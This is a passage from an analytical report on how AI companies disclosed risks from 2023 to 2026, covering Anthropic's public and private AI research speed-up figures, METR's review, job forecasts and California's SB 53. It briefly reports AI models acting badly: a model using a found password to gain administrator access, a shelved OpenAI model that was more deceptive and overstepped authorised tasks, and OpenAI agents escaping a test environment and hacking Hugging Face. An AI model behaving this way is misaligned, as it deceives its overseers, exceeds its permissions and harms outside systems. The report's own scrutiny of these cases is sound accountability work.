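The companies could be sincere and still be wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence, because models do far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

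If they are right, the developers' warnings are mistaken but sincere, like the reassurances about British beef. Nobody has produced a record of an executive saying in private that the danger was smaller than he claimed in public.

Others think the companies' warnings are still too mild. The Council on Foreign Relations article praises Anthropic for raising the alarm but says the company "understated" both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

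### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Most statements about extinction are impossible to check because they concern something that hasn't happened. But a company has figures on how fast its research is going, which can be used to check its claims about that speed. In 2026 an outside group saw some of these figures.

Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous it judges its models to be. It sent the part of its February report about automated research to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the evidence in the report was not enough to prove it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

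The next report came in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Mowshowitz, who at first doubted the value of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one contained much alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

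Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties precautions to what its models can do, Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI as a warning sign. In the public version of the report, the company said it had not reached that point. It gave METR more information in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions, and SiliconANGLE quotes a further caveat from the public one.

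| | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the speed-up | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Confidence | "We are less confident in this assessment" than before | The estimate is more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

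Anthropic's public statement agreed with its private best guess, so it was not false. But it gave no number, so readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. With a threshold at 2, that difference matters more than anything else in the statement. Glenn Seaborg's 1965 letter to Congress about reactor accidents had the same defect.

The gap was still much narrower than those in the tobacco and nuclear records, and it concerned a warning sign rather than a harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

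Anthropic also discussed the subject openly. A month after the August report, Amodei centred his call for a slowdown on AI's role in building AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company had reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's findings. He was surprised that so many observers were surprised, since people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops".

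### What METR measured

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

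Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. These team members would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is a score that combines many tests of ability. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

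| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the composite score | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the tests are. METR found that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

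METR was confident that the company had not simply used more computing power to train its models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had played a large part a year earlier. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

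A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If better methods alone caused the doubling, researchers would have to be finding them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

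rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, the labour needed rises with the square of the number of discoveries, so two to three times the discoveries would take 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The closeness of the two figures is suggestive, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

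News reports dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before. But the estimate was about tasks with clear answers, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

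### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say they could freely share their broad conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The redactions include their reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration and their analysis of what might slow it down.

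Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

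Who was kept uninformed is some evidence of the motive, as it was with the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study. Anthropic showed its figures to an outside evaluator with no competing product and hid them from its rivals, which fits the explanation it gave. But the public could not see them either, so the redactions don't rule out that the company also feared a public reaction. A company mainly worried about alarming the public would have had more reason to suppress METR's conclusions than the evidence behind them, yet the conclusions were published.

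Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if METR could not have published without them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

### The threshold and the share sale

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It revised its prospectus twice in the two weeks after publication. The 2 November version had new text on AI safety, Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Cotra reports that in this version the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold.

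Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if it observes, or expects to observe, progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. The company said it had met the threshold because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

That wording meant Anthropic did not have to withdraw its August statement. Cotra thinks METR's findings mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic can reply that METR compared recent progress with an average rate, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which might be higher. But because the policy also covers expected progress, "not yet by a factor of 2" was an incomplete answer, and readers in August also needed to know what the company expected to happen next.

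The admission looks like a statement against interest, and a great deal of money was at stake. The Chinese technology journalist 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the two revised versions of the prospectus and found that the later one gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. At the midpoint, Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion from the offering and a private sale, and each $1 change in the share price would change that total by nearly $800 million. The later version also disclosed that a model had used a password it found to gain administrator access to a computer system, which no company would include to attract buyers.

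Acceleration is different, because investors may welcome it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, and will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A prospective investor could therefore take the threshold as a sign that the plan was working. The company also had a legal reason to be frank, since shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus. So the filing is reliable evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to defend in court, but weaker evidence that it was willing to be candid against its own interests.

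### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind said AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

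In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose a laboratory used to improve by 10 points a year, all through its staff. If the easy ideas run out, the same staff might manage only 7 points, with AI contributing the other 3. AI would then be a major factor in the year's gains, although the pace had not changed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, or have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely for any help AI gives researchers.

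The two explanations for the company's best results are harder to reconcile. In October, in an account of how safe the technology is, the company credited computing power and investment. In November, in an interview about new products, Kavukcuoglu credited AI. The company had an incentive to present progress as steady and people as in charge on the first occasion, and to present progress as remarkable on the second. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that either statement misreported what the company believed. Someone with the sort of access METR had at Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the index before and after October.

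### The model OpenAI did not release

Actions can support a warning better than words if the developer gives something up by taking them. On 28 September 2026, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

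OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned and spared its competitors a new rival for a month or more. A company that talked about danger only to make its products sound impressive would have had no reason to do this.

The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions might also have lost the company customers, so ordinary quality control could have led to the same decision. The news made OpenAI look responsible in a month when it was asking governments to trust it. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety standards could stop a release, which Altman's speeches could not show, but it doesn't show how much money the company would be willing to lose over a year-long delay.

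A developer can also use a model without releasing it. Anthropic said in August that it had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than anything it sold. Axios reported that the company was not slowing its development more broadly, and METR's findings suggest that models used only inside the company can still help build the next ones.

### Grades

| Question | Danger of advanced AI in general | Anthropic's speed-up, August 2026 | DeepMind's speed-up, October 2026 |
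|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Documented | Documented | Not shown |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Fear of backlash as a reason to say less | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI suspected that AI posed a general danger and said so, which makes them more like the biologists of 1974 than the cigarette makers. Their milder tone in 2024 and 2025 and the mild language of Anthropic's prospectus might have been strategic, but no internal record shows the reason for either.

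Anthropic's August statement is the only one here with a documented gap between what the company knew privately and what it said publicly. It left out how close the company was to its own threshold. The recorded reason for the company's later redactions is competition. No message, minute or testimony shows anyone at the three companies proposing to play down a catastrophic risk for fear of the public, regulators or lawsuits. However, hardly any of their files are open, and in 1965 there was no such public evidence about the cigarette companies either.

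## What AI companies have said about jobs, 2023 to 2026

Forecasts about jobs, unlike warnings of extinction, can soon be checked, because governments count unemployed people every month. OpenAI staff helped produce one of the first estimates, published in March 2023. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. It counted a task as affected if a model could at least halve the time it took. This was not a forecast of job losses, because saving time can make a worker either more valuable or unnecessary.

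### Who predicted what

In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The American labour force has roughly 170 million people, so 10 per cent unemployment would mean about 17 million unemployed, compared with about 7 million in late 2026.

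Other executives disagreed about the danger. Rogelberg (2026) describes their positions in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, and these positions appear below next to what each executive's company sells.

| Speaker | What the company sells | Position on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | ChatGPT to the public, models to businesses | June 2025: "A lot of jobs will go away", but people will find new things to do |
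| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Office software and AI assistants, largely to employers | AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chips to companies that build and run AI | AI will not affect the number of jobs |
| David Solomon, Goldman Sachs | Banking and investment services | The United States has always created new jobs after a disruption |

Commercial interest doesn't predict these positions well. Microsoft's Suleyman and Nvidia's Huang disagree, though both companies earn more when businesses spend more on AI. Like IBM in the 1950s, AI sellers attract employers with savings that alarm employees.

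In *The billion-dollar justification*, Stout (2026) argues that AI companies need people to fear for their jobs because the fear justifies the money investors have given them. He runs another AI company, webAI, so he has his own reason to criticise the largest ones. His theory also does not fully fit what Amodei has said. In the same interview, Amodei suggested redistributing perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue, and said this was "not in my economic interest". Suggesting a tax does a company little harm until a government takes it up, but a company that only wanted to advertise its savings would probably not have raised the idea.

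### Softer forecasts before the share sales

On 26 May 2026, Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and he warned that it still might. Altman had already predicted in 2025 that new work would replace the old, so Rogelberg overstates the change in his views by calling it a reversal.

Amodei also sounded more hopeful that month. If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, he said, people will do the remaining 10 per cent, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Economists compare this to the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. For employment, the arithmetic is:

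jobs after ÷ jobs before = growth in output ÷ growth in output per worker

If each worker produces ten times as much, customers must also buy ten times as much for employment to stay the same. If they buy only three times as much, seven in ten jobs disappear. Amodei's argument is therefore reassuring only if demand grows almost as fast as productivity.

Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) points out that the softer talk came just before the expected IPOs of OpenAI and Anthropic, while public hostility to AI was rising. That timing is suspicious, but unemployment had also stayed low, which gave honest forecasters a reason to change their minds.

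Amodei's next statement does not fit this suspicion well. In June he wrote that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). He proposed insuring workers against falls in pay, giving tax relief to companies that kept their staff and, if demand for labour fell permanently, paying everyone a basic income. The money might come from taxes on AI companies and higher capital gains taxes, which few investors would have welcomed.

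### What Anthropic told different audiences

In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, says this left the company publicly holding two positions at once. The two positions are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because McCrory's forecast covered one year and Amodei's covered up to five.

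Two months later Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) reports that the scenarios range from barely perceptible change to growth of 15 per cent a year and nearly a fifth of office workers unemployed. Almost any outcome would fall in that range, so the scenarios are informative only if readers know how likely each one is.

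Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that the October prospectus listed job displacement as a risk, but only because it might cost Anthropic money. The filing mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention deskilling, the loss of skills people stop practising. This criticism applies partly to prospectuses in general, since they exist to warn shareholders about their own losses.

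Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Fear of litigation also shaped what cigarette companies put in writing, but Anthropic was describing a risk from statements it had already made, and it did not give that risk as a reason to say less. It apparently expected public hostility too. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, CNBC reported before the filing that the prospectus would discuss public anger about AI.

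McCrory was free to contradict his chief executive in public, which speaks well of Anthropic. But his finding also favored companies that sell AI, so its publication doesn't show how Anthropic would handle an unfavorable one.

### What OpenAI's economists could publish

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, and that at least two of its economic researchers had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September and told colleagues in a farewell message that there was a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Cunningham moved to METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed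 Anthropic's research speed.

A summary of WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* includes the company's side. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, urged OpenAI to lead responsibly and take agency for outcomes. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. None of this rules out the possibility that the company also held back unwelcome results.

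Cunningham's complaint is more credible because he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups. But nobody has published a study that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company blocked sound research or research it thought was weak.

There is one report of a wider gap between what AI executives say about jobs in private and in public. Axios wrote in 2025 that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same deep concern about jobs as Amodei. It did not name them, so readers cannot compare their private statements with their public ones.

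### Amazon's robots

Amazon develops AI and robots both to sell and to use in its own business, which employs more than a million people. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picked, packed and delivered. Executives had told the board that the company might avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033 while selling twice as many products.

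The documents also discussed replacing "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that works alongside people. The name "Ethyl" omitted the word "lead" for a similar purpose, although warehouse robots don't poison people as lead does.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, and that it was not telling executives to avoid particular words. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, though seasonal hiring is weak evidence of how many permanent staff it will want in 2033.

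Amazon had been more open about office jobs. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. The company cut about 14,000 office jobs that October. Jassy then told investors the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". By May 2026 Rogelberg was listing Amazon among the companies that had cited AI as a reason for cuts.

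### Layoffs blamed on AI

An employer can also exaggerate AI's role. A company that hired too many people in a boom may prefer to tell investors that new technology has made those workers unnecessary. This practice is called "AI washing". The OECD's *AI Leaders Warn of Potential Mass Job Displacement Due to Automation* (2026), a page that collects news coverage, lists a Fortune article in which Altman confirms that some companies do it. Altman is probably right, but he also benefits from this explanation because it shifts blame for layoffs away from his product.

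Counts of these layoffs rely on the reasons employers gave. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counted nearly 55,000 American layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Even if every company told the truth, AI would account for roughly 0.3 per cent of the total.

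The true effect could still be larger, because these counts leave out people who would otherwise have been hired. The 1961 study of office computers, which found only nine layoffs, also left them out. Amazon's plan to avoid 600,000 hires would add no layoffs to Goldman's figure.

Goldman also estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. That is more than the number of layoffs, but a graphic designer who loses a job in Chicago can't easily become an electrician in Texas. Much of the construction work will also end when the buildings are finished.

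### Total employment and young workers

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring appeared to have stalled, but there was no sign of the mass unemployment that Amodei had said could come.

Because a national average can hide damage in a few occupations, McCrory and a colleague, Maxim Massenkoff, identified jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate. They found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers in those jobs. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) adds that advertisements for software engineering jobs had risen more since May 2025 than the average for other jobs. Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, also found no significant change in the mix of occupations or in how long people in exposed jobs stayed unemployed.

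McCrory's comparison misses graduates looking for their first job, the group for whom Amodei's forecast matters most. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted in any occupation. Such a graduate would not raise the unemployment rate of junior analysts or programmers, however long they searched.

Payroll records avoid this problem because they count people in work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that since late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. The researchers compared workers within the same company, so a general slump at one employer could not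 explain the result, and it held when they excluded technology firms.

The study still can't prove that AI was the cause. Companies that use ADP are not a random sample of employers. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and a firm that has to cut spending may stop recruiting beginners in some occupations before others. McCrory accepts that young people in exposed jobs are finding it harder to get work, but notes that the labour market since 2022 has cooled more than in any earlier period without a recession. When companies neither hire nor fire much, people looking for a first job suffer most. The Miami Herald reported that large technology companies hire nearly 50 per cent fewer graduates than before the pandemic, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison starts years before ChatGPT.

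Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured exposure to AI partly with estimates from the 2023 OpenAI paper and Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude. Independent economists therefore depend on AI companies for some of their best measurements, so the dispute at OpenAI matters beyond the one team involved.

### Which forecasts the data can judge

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
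|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI would have eliminated more entry-level office jobs | May 2026 | Wrong, by his own account |
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Not yet; the earliest date has passed |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Not yet; the fall among young workers is much smaller |
| McCrory: AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Correct so far |
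| Suleyman: AI could automate most white-collar work | Late 2027 at the latest | Open; employment figures can't settle what AI is able to do |
| Huang: AI will not affect the number of jobs | None | Fits the totals so far, but has no date at which it could fail |

Amodei said "could", so even 4 per cent unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong. His deadline may also have moved. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported on 25 November that Amodei was warning about entry-level jobs over the next five years, which would end in late 2031. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, he added in early December that employment risks might affect how fast the United States deploys AI, but he opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

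### Grades

| Question | Anthropic: office jobs | OpenAI: economic harm | Amazon: warehouse hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Documented | Inferred | Documented |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented | Not shown |
| Fear of backlash as a reason to say less | Not shown | Not shown | Inferred |

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suspected that AI would do large harm to jobs and said so publicly. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, also acknowledged publicly that jobs would be lost. This report's grade for how much OpenAI knew depends on accounts from former employees and unnamed sources.

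Amazon comes closest to strategic understatement, because its documents included both a plan to hire fewer people and softer words for the machines. But the company was only considering those words. Proving understatement would require a public statement in which Amazon made the effect on hiring sound smaller than its executives had told the board.

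## How to read an AI developer's risk statement

AI developers have reasons both to play risk down and to play it up. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast and to convince governments that the risks were acceptable, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That week OpenAI said a forthcoming model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. This could suggest to investors that the product was powerful and to officials that the company was careful.

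Whether a statement tends to overstate or understate risk depends on whom the company was addressing and what it wanted them to do, as well as on who is speaking.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things, but gets vaguer as their interests diverge.

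Suppose a developer knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public thinks every level is equally likely. The developer always wants people to react as if the risk were 10 points lower than it is. It can't credibly give an exact figure, because the developer would subtract 10 if people believed the figure, and would subtract more if they corrected for that.

If a developer wants people to assume a risk 10 points lower than its true figure, on a scale of 0 to 100, the most it can credibly tell them is whether the risk is "below 70" or "above 70". People who hear "below 70" will assume about 35, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above 70" will assume about 85. A developer whose true figure is 70 wants them to assume 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the two statements. If its figure is lower, it does better by saying "below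 70", and if its figure is higher, it does better by saying "above 70", so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted people to assume a risk 25 or more points lower than its true figure, nothing it said would be informative.

A speaker who is only moderately biased and isn't lying can still make a vague statement. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was vague in this way, although the company gave an outside evaluator better figures. A precise number is more useful than a vague one only if someone can check it.

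### What silence reveals

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied speakers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, and anyone can verify a score once a company publishes it. The company with a 10 publishes. People then know that any silent company scored 9 or less and would assume an average score of 5, so the company with a 9 publishes too. The company with an 8 then has the same reason to publish, and so on down the list. Only the company with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, and people can infer its score from its silence.

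This result fails when outsiders don't know whether the speaker has any information to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model's risk is high, and companies publish good test results but hide bad ones. If everyone knows that every company has tested its model, silence means the risk is high. If only half of companies have tested, silence raises the probability from 20 to about 33 per cent. If one in ten has tested, silence raises it to about 22 per cent.

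A promoter can make its silence less revealing by appearing to know nothing. When Commissioner John Palfrey told a campaigner that no new reactor study existed, he made the Atomic Energy Commission's silence look like ignorance. A company can also avoid having results to hide by not running studies. Meta employees complained that lawyers were blocking research before it began. Silence is therefore more revealing under a law that requires companies to test their models than under one that only requires them to publish any tests they run.

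### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the risk is high once a reader has heard a statement:

probability = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × l)

Here p is the reader's probability that the risk is high before hearing the statement, h is the chance of hearing the statement if the risk is high, and l is the chance of hearing it if the risk is low. The values of h and l below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers. In each row, p is 20 per cent.

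| What the reader hears | Chance if risk is low | Chance if risk is high | Probability afterwards that risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's reassurance | 95% | 70% | 16% |
| Reassurance from an independent check | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| A warning from a developer that rarely warns | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| A warning from a developer that gains by warning | 30% | 50% | 29% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 0.14 ÷ 0.90, which is about 0.16. The reassurance lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.2, because the developer would probably have given it anyway.

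The first and third rows could describe the same developer, since a company that reassures people 95 per cent of the time when risk is low warns them the other 5 per cent. Its reassurances are almost no evidence of low risk, but its warnings deserve attention. If critics are right that warnings are partly marketing, a warning still raises the probability, but by much less, as the fourth row shows. People who disagree about a company's motives can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same warning.

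### Six checks

The earlier cases suggest ways to judge whether a statement is closer to the first row or the second, or to the third or the fourth.

| Check | What to ask | A case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What did the speaker give up? | The biologists of 1974 stopped their own experiments |
| Consistency | Did investors, officials and the public hear the same thing? | Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on its website, then told a regulator this was no admission |
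| Access | Could an outsider see the evidence and publish an unwelcome finding? | Ethyl had a veto over the Bureau of Mines report |
| Redactions | What is missing, and who was not allowed to see it? | The Atomic Energy Commission showed its drafts to industry but not to the public |
| Precision | Could a number or date prove the speaker wrong? | Glenn Seaborg told Congress that an accident could be worse, but not how much worse |
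| Earlier accuracy | How did the speaker's previous statements turn out? | Sam Altman admitted that his forecast about office jobs had been wrong |

None of these checks is reliable alone. A company that tells everyone the same falsehood passes the consistency check. The summary of the 1970s Reactor Safety Study was precise but overconfident. Robert Kehoe's claims about lead went unrefuted for decades because the industry controlled the research. Access can also be partial, as when METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's research speed but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

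### Legal duties to tell the truth

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also describe truthfully how well they follow their own safety frameworks. They must send the state an assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

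The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This is close to the distinction between sincere error and strategic understatement, except that a sincere error must also have been reasonable. Thomas Midgley seems to have believed that leaded exhaust was harmless, but he had no measurements, so his statements might not have counted as reasonable.

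An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that weakened SB 53, the state's AI bill. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, a thousandth of the damage that counts as a catastrophe. They also made the summaries of internal risks confidential. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law would not apply if Congress overrode state rules on AI, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

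A reader of that article objected that the ban gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The required reports prevent complete silence, but executives don't have to write essays or answer interviewers' questions. The good-faith exemption should protect most honest speakers, though a cautious lawyer may still advise saying less.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach depends on someone checking the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

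California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In July the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the allegation is true and both counts use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI told investigators about more than 50 incidents that it did not disclose to the public.

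Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson replied that the suit singled OpenAI out for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Fortune reports that Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT.

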